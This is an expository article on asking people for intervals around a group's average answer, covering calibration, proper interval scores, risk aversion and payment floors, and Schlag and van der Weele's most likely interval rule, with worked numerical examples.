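# Asking people for a range that contains a group's average answer, and paying for narrow correct ranges: scoring rules, bonuses and calibration

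## What a lower and an upper bound for a group's average can mean

Belief elicitation means asking people what they expect and recording their answers as numbers that can be compared with one another or with the facts. Researchers often ask people to predict a large group's average answer or behavior, and pay a little extra for accuracy. *Scaling Charitable Incentives* (2025), for example, asked 1,200 survey respondents to predict an average daily step count. Anyone within 5% of the true value could win reward points worth 500 Japanese yen, with at most 24 winners, drawn by lottery if many people qualified. The same respondents made similar paid predictions about health, prosocial attitudes and participation rates.

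Laboratory experiments use the same method on a smaller scale. In *Spot on for liars! How public scrutiny influences ethical behavior*, thirteen people in a session reported the outcomes of die rolls, and each guessed beforehand what the other twelve would report on average. A guess within 0.1 of the actual average earned €12, and one that missed by more than 0.5 earned €2. The experimenters asked for the mean because they wanted people to think about the group's norm more than about what each individual might do.

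Both studies asked for a single number, which leaves out how sure the person is. Schlag and van der Weele (2015), in *A method to elicit beliefs as most likely intervals*, illustrate the problem with a company that consults an expert on next month's oil price. The company can't judge risk from a single price. A probability for every possible price would fully describe the expert's belief, but providing that takes a lot of time and some fluency with probability. A lower and an upper bound are easier to provide, and they show both where the expert expects the price to be and how uncertain the expert is.

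Suppose 2,000 people answer a survey question on a scale from 0 to 100. Their mean answer is the *group average*, and someone who has not seen the results has to predict it. This predictor's *belief distribution* is the set of probabilities they give to the possible values of the group average. Suppose it is roughly normal (bell-shaped) and centred on 60, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the centre) of 8. The predictor then thinks there is about a two-in-three chance that the group average lies between 52 and 68.

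The predictor now states an *interval*, say 50 to 70, which has a *width* of 20. The interval is a *hit* if it contains the true group average. Its *subjective coverage* is the probability the predictor gives to a hit, which is about 79% for 50 to 70. Subjective coverage depends only on what the predictor believes, so it is the same whether the survey's real average is 61 or 20.

### Three kinds of spread

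People can interpret a question about "the range" of a group's average in at least three ways. The first is the spread of individual answers. In the example, the standard deviation across the 2,000 respondents is 25, so people disagree a great deal. The second is the sampling error of the mean, or how much the average would change if the researcher drew a fresh sample of the same size. The third is the predictor's own uncertainty about the mean, which is what the researcher wants.

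The sampling error is the standard deviation of the individual values divided by the square root of the number of people. *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) gives the example of 36 people whose blood sugar has a standard deviation of 30, so the sampling error is 30 / √36 = 5. Ten thousand simulated repetitions of the same study gave 5.01. For the survey here, the sampling error is 25 / √2000, or about 0.56 points on the scale.

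The table puts the three side by side. For comparison it centres all of them on 60 and treats all of them as bell-shaped.

| Kind of spread | Standard deviation | Range holding the middle half |
|---|---|---|
| Individual answers | 25 | 43 to 77 |
| Sampling error of the mean | 0.56 | 59.6 to 60.4 |
| The predictor's uncertainty about the mean | 8 | 54.6 to 65.4 |

The predictor is about fourteen times less certain than the sampling error would suggest, because the sampling error measures the uncertainty that remains after a researcher has collected 2,000 answers, and the predictor has collected none. If the target is the average of these particular 2,000 people, sampling error does not enter the prediction, since that average is a fixed number. If the predictor's belief is about the wider population they were drawn from, sampling error adds to the uncertainty about the survey result, but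 it raises the standard deviation only from 8 to about 8.02.

Mixing up the three has large effects in opposite directions. A predictor who answers with the range of the middle half of individuals, 43 to 77, has given an interval that, by their own beliefs, has about a 96% chance of containing the mean. A predictor who has taken a statistics course and answers with a textbook 95% confidence interval, 58.9 to 61.1, has given one with about an 11% chance. A researcher who sees only the bounds would think the first predictor very unsure and the second very sure, though both hold the same belief.

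Researchers who collect expert judgements in medicine expect people to confuse uncertainty about a group's average with differences between individuals. In *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021) warn that experts who draw on their own experience may report how much patients vary when the question is how well the expert knows the average rate. *How much can we learn about missing data?* lists confusion over whether a question concerns group means or individuals among the common misconceptions that training could prevent. These warnings come from practice and don't include counts of how often people make the mistake.

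Better measurements exist for a related task, reading charts. Zhang, Heck and colleagues, in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, ran three randomised experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and tenure-track faculty. Readers who saw only the precision of an estimated mean could significantly overestimate a treatment's effect, while those who also saw the variation between individuals judged it more accurately. Two earlier experiments, reported in *How visualizing inferential uncertainty can mislead readers about treatment effects* (2020), found that people would also pay more for a treatment after seeing the narrower kind of interval, which shows only the precision of the mean. According to *Common statistical errors in systematic reviews*, confusing the standard deviation with the standard error is one of the most common data entry errors researchers make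 in such reviews. None of these people were predicting a group average, so the evidence is indirect. Still, if trained scientists confuse two of the three spreads with the numbers in front of them, survey respondents are unlikely to keep all three apart without help.

Naming the average in each part of the question helps, though respondents can still misread it. *Preparing early economic evaluations* asked hospital staff and managers for their best estimate of an average length of stay, and then for the lowest and highest credible values of that average.

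### Why one interval cannot show calibration

A person's *hit rate* is the share of their intervals that contain the true value. *Calibration* is agreement between that hit rate and the confidence that the person states or a researcher requests. Someone who gives many 90% intervals is well calibrated if nine in ten contain the true value. If only six in ten do, the intervals are too narrow for that confidence, which psychologists call *overprecision*.

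All of these are properties of sets of intervals. A single interval either contains the true value or misses it, and either result is compatible with any level of confidence short of complete certainty. In *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, the writer tries to give a 50% range for the American football player Tom Brady's career passing yardage. The writer starts with a rough range of 20,000 to 100,000 yards, then widens it to 13,000 to 150,000 because people's ranges tend to be too narrow. The true figure, 89,214, lies inside both. The writer notes that the widening turned out to be unnecessary but acknowledges that this is "just one example". Good 50% ranges should miss half the time, so a single hit is almost no evidence of whether the range was too wide, too narrow or about right.

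A well-calibrated person who gives 90% intervals for twenty unrelated quantities should expect eighteen of them to contain the true value. The chance that ten or fewer do is below one in a hundred thousand, so a researcher who sees only ten can be confident that the intervals are miscalibrated.

Researchers can also pool judgements across people. Moore and Healy (2008) describe a group of quiz takers who are each at least 90% sure they scored below 5 out of 10, when 20% of them scored above 5. The group's judgements are overprecise, although this doesn't show which individuals were too confident. Pooling gives weaker evidence when people predict a group average, because they all face the same true value, whereas each quiz taker has a separate true score. Suppose 500 people give 90% intervals for one survey result and 250 of them miss. They could be overprecise, or half of them could have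 missed one surprising result, perhaps because they had all read the same misleading news story. Asking many people about many different averages is a much better test than asking them all about one.

Researchers also disagree about what a poor hit rate proves. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A subjectivist view of calibration*, reviewed theorems on when a coherent Bayesian, someone whose probabilities obey the rules of probability and who updates them accordingly, expects to be calibrated. Dorst (2023), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, uses a related idea to object to standard practice. Dorst argues that rational people can be miscalibrated on a given test, so researchers should first work out which departures from calibration to expect from rational people on that test, then compare real people with that prediction. Dorst makes the case in detail for questions with two possible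 answers and suggests that it carries over to intervals. If so, a set of intervals can still be fairly described as overprecise, but that alone does not show that the people who gave them reasoned badly.

### Intervals without a stated confidence level

Suppose the researcher asks for "a range" and leaves it there. The predictor in the example could honestly reply with any of these:

| Subjective coverage | Interval | Width |
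|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54.6 to 65.4 | 10.8 |
| 80% | 49.7 to 70.3 | 20.5 |
| 90% | 46.8 to 73.2 | 26.3 |
| 95% | 44.3 to 75.7 | 31.4 |

The belief is the same in every row. Inferring a belief from an interval's width is just as unreliable. An interval of width 10.8 may come from this predictor aiming at 50%, or from a far more confident predictor (standard deviation about 3.3) aiming at 90%. Width alone cannot distinguish a difference in knowledge from a difference in how people understood the question.

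Everyday conversation gives little guidance on which confidence level to choose. *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a dinner guest who says "5:30ish" when asked for an arrival time. "Between 5 and 8" would be more likely to be right but much less useful. People routinely give up some accuracy to be informative, and one participant suggests that ordinary ranges are somewhere near the 50% level.

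Naming a level removes the ambiguity in principle but works less well in practice. *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, a survey of elicitation methods by Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014), cites experiments by Yaniv and Foster in which people seemed to treat a 50% interval as the right balance between accuracy and precision, even when asked for a much higher level. This fits the finding, noted in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008), that 90% intervals typically contain the truth only about half the time. It also suggests that people may know how uncertain they are but answer a different question from the one asked. The LessWrong participant is unpersuaded by this kind of defence, because people could widen the range when specifically asked for 90%, whatever they do in everyday conversation. *Health Opportunity Costs* instead asked its experts for 80%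 intervals, on the grounds that these typically show less overconfidence.

An interval for a quantity also differs from an interval for a probability. Anyone can check "The group average is between 47 and 73" once the survey is in. The survey cannot check "The chance that the group average exceeds 50 is between 80% and 95%", because it shows whether the average exceeds 50, not how likely that was. An interval for a probability is for people who do not have one definite probability in mind. A predictor with the single belief distribution described above does not need one, since that distribution puts the chance at about 89%.

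Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill, in *Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs*, measure intervals of this second sort with bets on urns. An urn might hold 100 balls, at least 30 of them red and at least 50 blue, with the colours of the rest unknown, so the chance of drawing red lies between 30% and 50%. The researcher looks for the urn that makes a person indifferent between betting on an event and betting on red, and also between betting against the event and betting on blue. Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill explicitly distinguish this method from rules for intervals about an unknown quantity. The two are easy to confuse when the group average is itself a percentage. "Between 55% and 65% of respondents will agree" gives an interval for a fact about the group, the share who agree, and not for a probability.

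### Why researchers pay, and what they worry about

Payment has two purposes, and the first is to encourage effort. Schlag and colleagues point out that people who are bored or tired may click through belief questions without thinking, especially at the end of a long experiment. They cite a 1996 study by Offerman and others in which half the participants indicated that without incentives they would have reported different beliefs, often easier ones. This result deserves some caution because it relies on people's own accounts of what they would have done.

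The second purpose of paying for accuracy is to give people less reason to misreport. Someone who has just kept money they could have shared may claim to expect everyone else to do the same, because that makes their choice look better. When accuracy is paid, a false claim can earn them less. Schlag and colleagues found no direct evidence of such distortions, but they take the possibility seriously because experiment participants are known to adjust their behaviour to what they think the experimenter wants.

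Payment can itself distort the range a person reports. *Predicting price intervals under exogenously induced stress* notes that if payment depends only on whether the range contains the truth, a participant may state a wider range than they believe. Our predictor could answer 0 to 100 and be paid every time. If only narrow ranges are paid, the predictor might instead answer 57 to 63 despite giving it less than a 30% chance of being correct. Statisticians call a payment rule *proper* if an honest report earns the most on average, but even a proper rule can fail to draw honest reports from people who prefer a safer payment to a higher average one.

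Paying for a stated belief can also affect a person's other choices. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2025) studies beliefs tied to a choice that the person has made, such as confidence in an answer, where a reward for the stated belief may alter the choice itself. Hedging is a related problem in games: a player who would lose money if a partner cheats can predict cheating and use the accuracy bonus as insurance. Questions about group averages are fairly resistant to both problems. One precaution that Schlag and colleagues list is to ask about the average behaviour of everyone in the partner's role, which weakens the link between the two payments. A respondent who is one of the 2,000 can also shift the group average by at most 0.05 points, even by switching an answer from 0 to 100.

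For these reasons, Schlag and colleagues do not always recommend payment. They think unpaid questions may work best when people are fresh, the question is simple and nobody has a motive to misreport, and they favour incentives for complex or tedious tasks. It is hard to check whether payment helped in a given case, because the true belief is typically unobservable. If a predictor says 47 to 73 without a bonus and 57 to 63 with one, the researcher cannot tell from the bounds alone whether the money made the predictor think harder or just made a narrow range look more profitable.

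## Formal analysis: scoring rules for a stated confidence level

The range that pays best depends on the payment rule. Under one family of rules, the researcher names a confidence level, such as 90%, and predictors earn the most on average by stating the range they actually believe has a 90% chance of containing the group's average answer.

### Proper and improper rules

A *scoring rule* is a formula that turns a report and the true value into a payment or a score. A rule is proper if no other report has a higher expected score than the honest one. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2004) calculate that expectation from the predictor's own belief distribution, so a rule can be proper even for people whose beliefs are badly wrong. Some rules, including those in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment* (Lindgren, 2026), produce a loss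 instead of a reward, and these are proper if the honest report has the lowest expected loss.

Rules that look reasonable can fail this test. Suppose a researcher asks for a full belief distribution and pays in proportion to the height of the predictor's curve at the true value. Gneiting and Raftery show that this rule is improper, even though it pays people more for putting more weight on the truth. The predictor from the earlier example, whose belief is centered on 60 with a standard deviation of 8, would expect to earn about 41% more by claiming near-certainty that the group average is 60 than by reporting the honest curve.

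### Building the interval score from two penalties

Suppose the predictor states an upper bound, U, and loses 1 cent for every point by which the true average falls below U, but 19 cents for every point by which it lies above. Raising U by a point costs 1 cent if the average is below U and saves 19 cents if it is above, so it is worth doing as long as the predictor believes the chance of the average being above U is greater than 1 in 20. The best U is therefore the value that the predictor believes the average has a 5% chance of exceeding, which statisticians call the 95% quantile. Swapping the two penalties gives a rule for the lower bound, L, and the best L is the value that the predictor believes the average has a 5% chance of falling below.

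The general version replaces the 5% with a/2, where a is 1 minus the confidence level. Adding the penalties for the two bounds and multiplying by 2/a gives the *interval score*. With x as the true value:

- loss = U − L, if x lies inside the interval
- loss = (U − L) + (2/a)(L − x), if x is below L
- loss = (U − L) + (2/a)(x − U), if x is above U

At 90% confidence a is 0.1, so each point of width costs 1 and each point by which the interval misses costs 20.

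To find the best bounds, differentiate the expected loss with respect to each of them and set the result to zero:

- for U: 1 − (2/a) × P(x > U) = 0, so P(x > U) = a/2
- for L: −1 + (2/a) × P(x < L) = 0, so P(x < L) = a/2

The second derivative with respect to each bound is 2/a times the height of the belief curve at that bound. This is never negative, so these conditions give a minimum. The belief does not have to be bell-shaped for the derivation to hold.

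The table shows what the predictor in the example would expect to lose by stating their honest 90% interval, or something else, when the researcher asks for 90%.

| Interval stated | Subjective coverage | Width | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 to 64 | 38% | 8.0 | 71.3 |
| 54.6 to 65.4 | 50% | 10.8 | 58.5 |
| 49.7 to 70.3 | 80% | 20.5 | 35.7 |
| 46.8 to 73.2 | 90% | 26.3 | 33.0 |
| 44.3 to 75.7 | 95% | 31.4 | 34.4 |
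| 0 to 100 | almost 100% | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Stating 56 to 64 more than doubles the expected loss, and stating 0 to 100 triples it. The penalty is much smaller near the optimum. A predictor who gives their 80% interval when asked for 90% expects to lose only 2.7 more points, which is less than 3 cents at a cent a point. The score discourages extreme misreporting, but payments this small give predictors little reason to work out whether their interval is an 85% or a 90% one.

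### From weather forecasts to experiments

The mathematics is older than its use in surveys. *Efficient Interval Scoring Rules* (Schlag and van der Weele, 2009) credits Aitchison and Dunsmore (1968) with working out the best intervals under rules of this type for a limited class of distributions, and Winkler (1972) with extending the analysis to more rules. Meteorologists then became interested because they routinely forecast temperatures as ranges. Winkler and Murphy (1979) showed that a forecaster who cares only about the average score will report the two quantiles derived above. Hamill and Wilks (1995) used an equivalent score for 50% intervals and remarked that "a strategy for gaming" it "was not obvious". Gneiting and Raftery (2007) point out that the remark is correct because the score is proper. Krawczyk (2011) later paid experimental participants by the same rule.

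Gneiting and Raftery also ran a simulation in which a fault was visible in the score but not in the hit rates or average widths. They generated a series that was easier to predict at some times than at others, and compared three methods of producing 95% intervals, with 100,000 intervals from each. All three had hit rates of about 95%. One method had the smallest average width, 3.79, compared with 4.00 for intervals based on the true quantiles. But its average loss was higher, 0.52 compared with 0.48, because its intervals shrank to a single point when the series was hardest to predict.

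Schmalensee's 1976 experiment on how people form expectations used a variant that adds a penalty for the distance between the true value and the midpoint of the interval. A hit near the edge therefore earns less than a hit in the middle. The same kind of differentiation shows that the best interval still has the requested coverage. But the two tails are equal only if the midpoint is also the median of the belief (the value with half the probability on either side). If the belief is lopsided, the penalty moves the midpoint towards the median and makes the tails unequal.

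### How respondents meet the rule

Respondents rarely see the whole formula. Thaler (2022), in *The Fake News Effect*, split it into its two halves. About 1,000 people on the online labour platform Mechanical Turk answered factual questions on subjects such as crime and climate change. For each question they entered "My Guess", "My Lower Bound" and "My Upper Bound", which represented the median and the 25% and 75% quantiles of their belief. One question was close to predicting a group average. Participants saw how pilot participants from one political party had scored on the quiz and predicted the score of those from the other party.

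In Thaler's scheme, each bound started at 100 points. The upper bound lost 3 points for every unit by which the true value exceeded it and 1 point for every unit by which the true value fell short. For the lower bound, the rates were reversed. The 3-to-1 ratio makes the quartiles the best bounds to enter, for the same reason that 19 to 1 gives the 5% and 95% quantiles. Our predictor should therefore enter 54.6 and 65.4. If the true value turns out to be 72, the lower bound earns 82.6 points and the upper bound 80.2. The total is 162.8, which is 200 minus the interval score at 50% confidence. The same relationship holds for any true value, unless the floor at zero points applies.

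Thaler (2021), in *Gender Differences in Motivated Reasoning*, applied the same scheme when asking respondents how many of 100 other participants they had outscored. Thaler also used the bounds to identify respondents whose interval was symmetric around their guess, since the mean and median of their beliefs were probably similar. The main results were nearly identical for this group.

A proper scoring rule rewards people for reporting their beliefs honestly, but it can't make those beliefs accurate. In Thaler's political experiment, the 50% intervals contained the true answer less than half the time, especially among strong partisans. If participants followed their incentives, their beliefs were miscalibrated.

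### Risk aversion widens the interval

The derivation assumes that people care only about the average payment. But most participants in belief experiments behave as if they are *risk averse*, preferring safer payments, according to the studies that Schlag and van der Weele cite in *A method to elicit beliefs as most likely intervals*. Misses are expensive under the interval score, so a risk-averse person will accept the guaranteed loss from a wider range to make them rarer.

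The effect can be fairly large. Suppose our predictor would give up 12 points to avoid a fair coin toss for 50 points. Under a standard formula for constant risk aversion, their best answer to a request for a 90% interval is about 44 to 76, a range they think has a 95% chance of containing the group average. A researcher who treated it as a 90% interval would underestimate how sure the predictor is about that average.

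One way to deal with risk attitudes is to pay people in chances of winning a prize. Thaler used points to set each person's probability of winning a single $10 bonus, on top of a $3 fee. Because there are only two possible outcomes, anyone who prefers winning to losing should want the highest probability of winning, however they feel about risk. Thaler notes that this replaces one assumption with another, that people value each percentage point of probability equally. Schlag and van der Weele add that such lotteries are harder to run and that some researchers doubt whether they make people risk-neutral in practice.

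Some simpler rules pay nothing for a miss and, for a given interval, the same amount for any hit. Schlag and van der Weele proved that no such rule elicits exactly the requested coverage for every single-peaked belief, even from risk-neutral people. Exact coverage requires a payment that depends on how far the truth lies from the interval or its bounds, which is harder to explain to respondents. Their own most likely interval rule pays only for hits, and it elicits intervals with a minimum coverage rather than an exact one.

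### What happens when pay cannot fall below zero

On a scale from 0 to 100, a predictor who states a range of 0 to 0 when the true average is 100 has an interval score of 2,000. No survey can collect a loss that large from a respondent. In practice, the researcher offers a starting sum, subtracts the loss, and pays nothing if the loss exceeds the sum. This floor at zero changes which range is best for the predictor to state.

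If our predictor starts with 100 points, the honest interval pays 73.7 when it contains the truth. The pay falls to zero once the truth lies 3.7 points outside the interval, so a miss of 20 points pays the same as a miss of 4. The rule is proper only because it penalizes large misses heavily, so capping the loss makes a narrower interval more attractive. The table gives the interval with the highest expected payment for a risk-neutral predictor when the researcher asks for a 90% interval and deducts one point of pay for each point of loss.

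| Starting sum | Best interval | Subjective coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 46.8 to 73.2 | 90% |
| 200 | 47.1 to 72.9 | 89% |
| 100 | 48.5 to 71.5 | 85% |
| 50 | 51.3 to 68.7 | 72% |
| 30 | 53.8 to 66.2 | 56% |

A starting sum of 200 gives people little incentive to depart from the honest interval. At 50, the honest interval has an expected payment of 21.6 points and the best interval 24.9, so someone who reports the best interval expects to earn 15% more than someone who follows the instructions. At 30, the expected payment for the honest interval is about a third of the highest possible.

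A starting sum of 2,000 points removes the distortion, but it makes the incentive look tiny. The honest predictor expects to keep 98.3% of the money, and a predictor who states 56 to 64 expects to keep 96.4%. At a cent a point, the researcher would have to set aside $20 per question to create an expected difference of 38 cents. Paying in lottery tickets does not solve this, because the probability of winning, like a payment, cannot fall below zero.

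Thaler's floor distorts the reported interval more when people are more uncertain. It rarely matters for someone with a standard deviation of 8, because the upper bound earns nothing only when the answer exceeds it by more than 33 units. For someone with a standard deviation of 40, on a question without a natural ceiling, the best upper bound falls from the 75% quantile to about the 68% quantile. The lower bound rises to match, so an interval that should have 50% coverage has about 37%. The least certain respondents therefore have the most reason to understate their uncertainty. Risk aversion has the opposite effect, and the two might roughly cancel in some samples.

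### Equal tails are not the most likely values

The interval score rewards people for reporting the interval with equal probability in each tail. This is also the narrowest interval with the requested coverage when a person's belief is symmetric with one peak, but the two intervals can differ greatly when the belief is lopsided.

Someone predicting the percentage of a group who cheated on a task may think values near zero are the most likely, with a long tail of higher ones. For a belief of this shape, which Schlag and van der Weele use in *A method to elicit beliefs as most likely intervals*, the best answer under the interval score at 50% confidence is 6% to 56%. That range leaves out values below 6%, which the person considers the most likely. The most likely half of the distribution runs from 0% to 25%, which is half as wide. Schmalensee's version of the score is not much better, with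 a best answer of about 5% to 52%.

Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018), in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*, use this to object to comparing forecasters by the score. In their example, the true distribution is again concentrated near zero. One forecaster gives the shortest interval with the requested 75% coverage, which is 0.13 wide. Another aims for equal tails but gets the bounds slightly wrong, giving an interval that is 0.19 wide and has only 70% coverage. Under the interval score, the wider, miscalibrated interval has the lower expected loss, 0.26 against 0.29. They conclude that forecasters might do better to abandon intervals and report whole distributions.

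That conclusion is too strong for surveys, where the researcher writes the question. The difficulty arises because the person judging the forecasts doesn't know which quantiles the forecasters had in mind. A survey can ask for one number that the group average has a 5% chance of falling below and another that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. The score then matches the request, which it would not do if the survey asked for "a range you are 90% sure of", because many ranges fit that description and only one of them minimises the expected loss.

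### Units, training and comparisons between people

The interval score is in the units of the quantity. An interval of 5,000 to 7,000 daily steps has a width of 2,000, while one of 50 to 70 on an attitude scale has a width of 20. If a researcher adds up the losses, the steps question dominates the total. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, discusses a logarithmic version, citing a post by Scott Garrabrant. It replaces the width with log(U/L) and the size of a miss with log(L/x) or log(x/U). Both intervals then have the same width, because 7,000/5,000 and 70/50 are both 1.4. The best bounds are still the same two quantiles, since taking logarithms preserves the order of the values. The logarithmic score fails for quantities that can be zero or negative, and it makes little sense for attitude scales whose zero point is arbitrary. Rescaling each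 question by its possible range is a simpler fix for those scales.

Greenberg was designing points for an app that trains people to be well calibrated, and eventually stopped requiring the scoring rule for intervals to be proper. Under proper scoring, one terrible answer could erase a user's total, and people who admitted ignorance by giving a huge interval received a huge penalty. Users in testing were also confused that a hit could lose points and a miss could gain them. Greenberg's replacement, the "Distance" rule, gives up to 10 points for a hit, with more for narrow intervals and for a true value near the centre, and limits the loss on any question to about 57 points.

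Greenberg acknowledges that the new rule is not proper. In the running example, with the app's published settings and a request for 90%, our predictor would maximise their expected points by stating roughly 39 to 81, an interval with 99% subjective coverage. Missing by 10 points loses only about 2 points, while widening the interval brings the likely values closer to its centre relative to its width. This may be acceptable in an app where users mainly want clear feedback, but in a study that treats the interval as a measurement of belief, it would make people look much less certain than they are.

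Cooke (2022), in *Comment on Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, objects to using the interval score to judge experts. Suppose all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The intervals 0.05 to 0.95 and 0.1 to 1 have the same width and the same 90% coverage, yet their expected losses are 0.95 and 1. The difference again comes from the score's preference for equal tails, and clear instructions deal with it. Letting experts choose their own confidence level creates a more serious problem. A central 80% interval has an expected loss of 0.9 and a central 2% interval one of 0.51, so an expert who wants a good score should claim almost no confidence and give an interval that is almost a single point. Researchers who pay by this rule therefore need to fix the level themselves and should not compare raw losses across levels.

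Cooke also argues that scoring rules for individual items are generally unfit for evaluating or combining experts. The average loss mixes how much people know with how well they judge their own uncertainty. Suppose a second predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 4, half that of the first, but this predictor states intervals of only 4 points on either side when asked for 90%. These intervals contain the truth about 68% of the time, so the second predictor is overprecise. Yet their expected loss is 21, against 33 for the first predictor, who is honest and perfectly calibrated. A researcher interested in calibration therefore has to look at the hit rate as well as the score.

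## Formal analysis: bonuses paid only when a narrow interval is correct

A researcher can also pay only for correct intervals, and pay more for narrower ones. This rule takes a sentence or two to explain, and nobody can end up owing money. But the researcher can set only a minimum for how confident people should be in their intervals, and their actual confidence is often far above it.

### The most likely interval rule

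Schlag and van der Weele worked out the properties of one such bonus, the *most likely interval rule*. The researcher first fixes the range of possible values, such as 0 to 100, and a minimum confidence c, which the paper calls gamma. With W as the width of the stated interval, a hit earns this share of the maximum bonus:

- (1 − W/range)^g, where g = (1 − c)/c

A miss earns nothing. If c is 1/2, then g is 1 and the payment falls linearly with the interval's width, so a correct interval 20 points wide on a scale from 0 to 100 earns 80% of the maximum. The same interval earns 64% if c is 1/3 and about 98% if c is 0.9. A higher minimum confidence reduces the penalty for width, which leads people to state wider intervals. Someone who states the whole scale to be safe earns nothing, whatever the value of c.

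In the first experiment to use the rule, players guessed a number between 110 and 170 that another player had chosen. They read in the instructions that a correct range would earn 15% of the difference between 60 and its width. This is the rule with c = 1/2, and it can be explained without a formula.

### Why the best interval contains the most likely values

Suppose a predictor has decided on a width of 20. A correct interval then pays the same wherever they put it, so they should put it where it is most likely to contain the group's average. If the values just above the upper bound seem more likely than those just above the lower bound, moving the interval up slightly raises the chance of being paid. The predictor from the earlier example, whose belief is bell-shaped and centred on 60, will choose 50 to 70.

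If a person's belief has a single peak, this sliding stops only when every value inside the interval is at least as likely as every value outside it. The argument doesn't depend on attitudes to risk, because anyone who likes money prefers a larger chance of the same payment.

Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, define the modal interval as the interval of a given width that is most likely to contain the truth. They prove that paying a fixed amount if the interval contains the truth, and nothing if it doesn't, is essentially the only rule that elicits it. Schlag and van der Weele's rule pays this way for a fixed width, and adds an incentive for choosing the width.

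### Proof that the interval reaches the minimum confidence

Let w be the width as a share of the range, and let M(w) be the highest probability that an interval of that width can contain, according to the predictor's beliefs. A risk-neutral predictor, who cares only about the average payment, wants to maximise (1 − w)^g × M(w). The slope of this expression with respect to w is:

- (1 − w)^g × [M′(w) − g × M(w)/(1 − w)]

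The first term in the square brackets is the probability gained by widening the interval slightly. The second is the cost of the lower payment for a hit.

The interval already contains the most likely values, so each extra slice adds less probability than the one before. Widening it to the full range would add the remaining probability, 1 − M(w), over the remaining width, 1 − w. The next slice must add at least as much as the average of all the remaining slices, so:

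- M′(w) ≥ (1 − M(w))/(1 − w)

Putting this into the brackets shows that they are at least (1 − M(w) − g × M(w))/(1 − w). Since 1 + g equals 1/c, that is the same as:

- (1 − M(w)/c)/(1 − w)

This is positive whenever M(w) is below c. The predictor gains by widening any interval whose subjective coverage is below c, so the best interval has a coverage of at least c. In an earlier version of the proof, Schlag and van der Weele made the probability outside the interval uniform. That can only lower the likelihood of the values next to the bounds, and leads to the same inequality.

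The minimum occurs exactly when all values seem equally likely. In that case M(w) equals w, and w × (1 − w)^g is largest when w equals c. A person whose c is 1/2 and who has no idea where on the scale the average lies should state an interval covering half the scale. Almost everyone else should be more than 50% sure of their interval.

### Ninety per cent coverage from a minimum of fifty

The predictor in the running example has a standard deviation of 8. The table shows what they would expect to earn from various intervals if c is 1/2 and the maximum bonus is 100 points.

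| Interval stated | Subjective coverage | Payment for a hit | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54.6 to 65.4 | 50% | 89.2 | 44.6 |
| 49.7 to 70.3 | 80% | 79.5 | 63.6 |
| 46.6 to 73.4 | 90.5% | 73.3 | 66.3 |
| 44.3 to 75.7 | 95% | 68.6 | 65.2 |
| 39.4 to 80.6 | 99% | 58.8 | 58.2 |
| 0 to 100 | almost 100% | 0 | 0 |

The best interval is 26.7 points wide and has about 90% coverage, although the minimum is 50%. An honest 50% interval would earn a third less on average.

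Lowering c to 1/3 reduces the best width only to 21.2 points and the coverage to about 81.5%. Raising c to 0.9 to try to get 90% intervals would make the best interval 41 points wide, with 99% coverage. The penalty for width is then so weak that a correct interval spanning 90 of the 100 points still earns 77% of the maximum.

The coverage also depends on how uncertain the person is. This table gives the best interval for risk-neutral people with bell-shaped beliefs on the same 0 to 100 scale.

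| Standard deviation of the belief | Width, c = 1/2 | Coverage, c = 1/2 | Width, c = 1/3 | Coverage, c = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.6 | 98.4% | 8.5 | 96.6% |
| 4 | 16.6 | 96.2% | 14.0 | 92.1% |
| 8 | 26.7 | 90.5% | 21.2 | 81.5% |
| 20 | 41.0 | 69.5% | 29.4 | 53.8% |

Uncertain people have to give up more of the payment for the same gain in probability, so they stop widening their intervals sooner. Width still rises with uncertainty, but much less than proportionally. The person in the bottom row is ten times as uncertain as the person in the top row, but when c is 1/2 their interval is only about four times as wide.

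### What a hit rate means under this rule

Because the rule sets no single confidence level, a researcher can't compare the hit rate with a nominal 50% or 90%. Suppose 70% of the intervals in a study with c at 1/2 contain the true value. The participants could be perfectly calibrated, with errors that have a standard deviation of 20, or they could be badly overprecise. For example, if their errors have a standard deviation of 8 but they believe it is 4, they will state intervals 16.6 points wide and feel 96% sure of each one, but only about 70% will contain the true value. A researcher who treated c as the target hit rate would call these overprecise participants underconfident.

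Comparisons between groups can mislead in the same way. If experts have a standard deviation of 4 and novices have one of 20, and all are perfectly calibrated, the experts' intervals will contain the truth 96% of the time and the novices' about 70%. Both groups have chosen the intervals that pay best, but a reader could easily conclude that the novices underestimate their own ignorance.

Asking people to estimate the probability that their interval contains the true average would help, because the researcher could then compare the hit rate with their estimates.

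The expected payment also changes little near the optimum. The predictor in the running example loses only 4% of their expected payment by stating their 80% interval instead of the best one, and less than 2% by stating their 95% interval. With a maximum bonus of $1, the 4% loss is 2.7 cents. So even someone who tries to maximise their earnings may state any of these intervals, and small differences in width between respondents' intervals are weak evidence that their beliefs differ.

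### The researcher's choice of range

The rule penalises an interval's width as a share of the range of possible values, so the choice of that range affects the answer. Percentages have natural limits. For the many quantities without them, Schlag and van der Weele suggest limits that comfortably include past observations, such as $1 to $200 for a barrel of oil. The rule treats a true value outside the limits as equal to the nearest limit.

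Suppose someone's belief about a group's average daily step count is centred on 6,000, with a standard deviation of 800. With c at 1/2, the best interval for this same belief depends on the range of answers the researcher allows. If the range is 0 to 10,000 steps, the best interval is about 2,670 steps wide and has 90% coverage. If it is 0 to 20,000, the width grows to about 3,320 and the coverage to 96%. If it is 4,000 to 8,000, the width falls to about 1,640 and the coverage to 70%.

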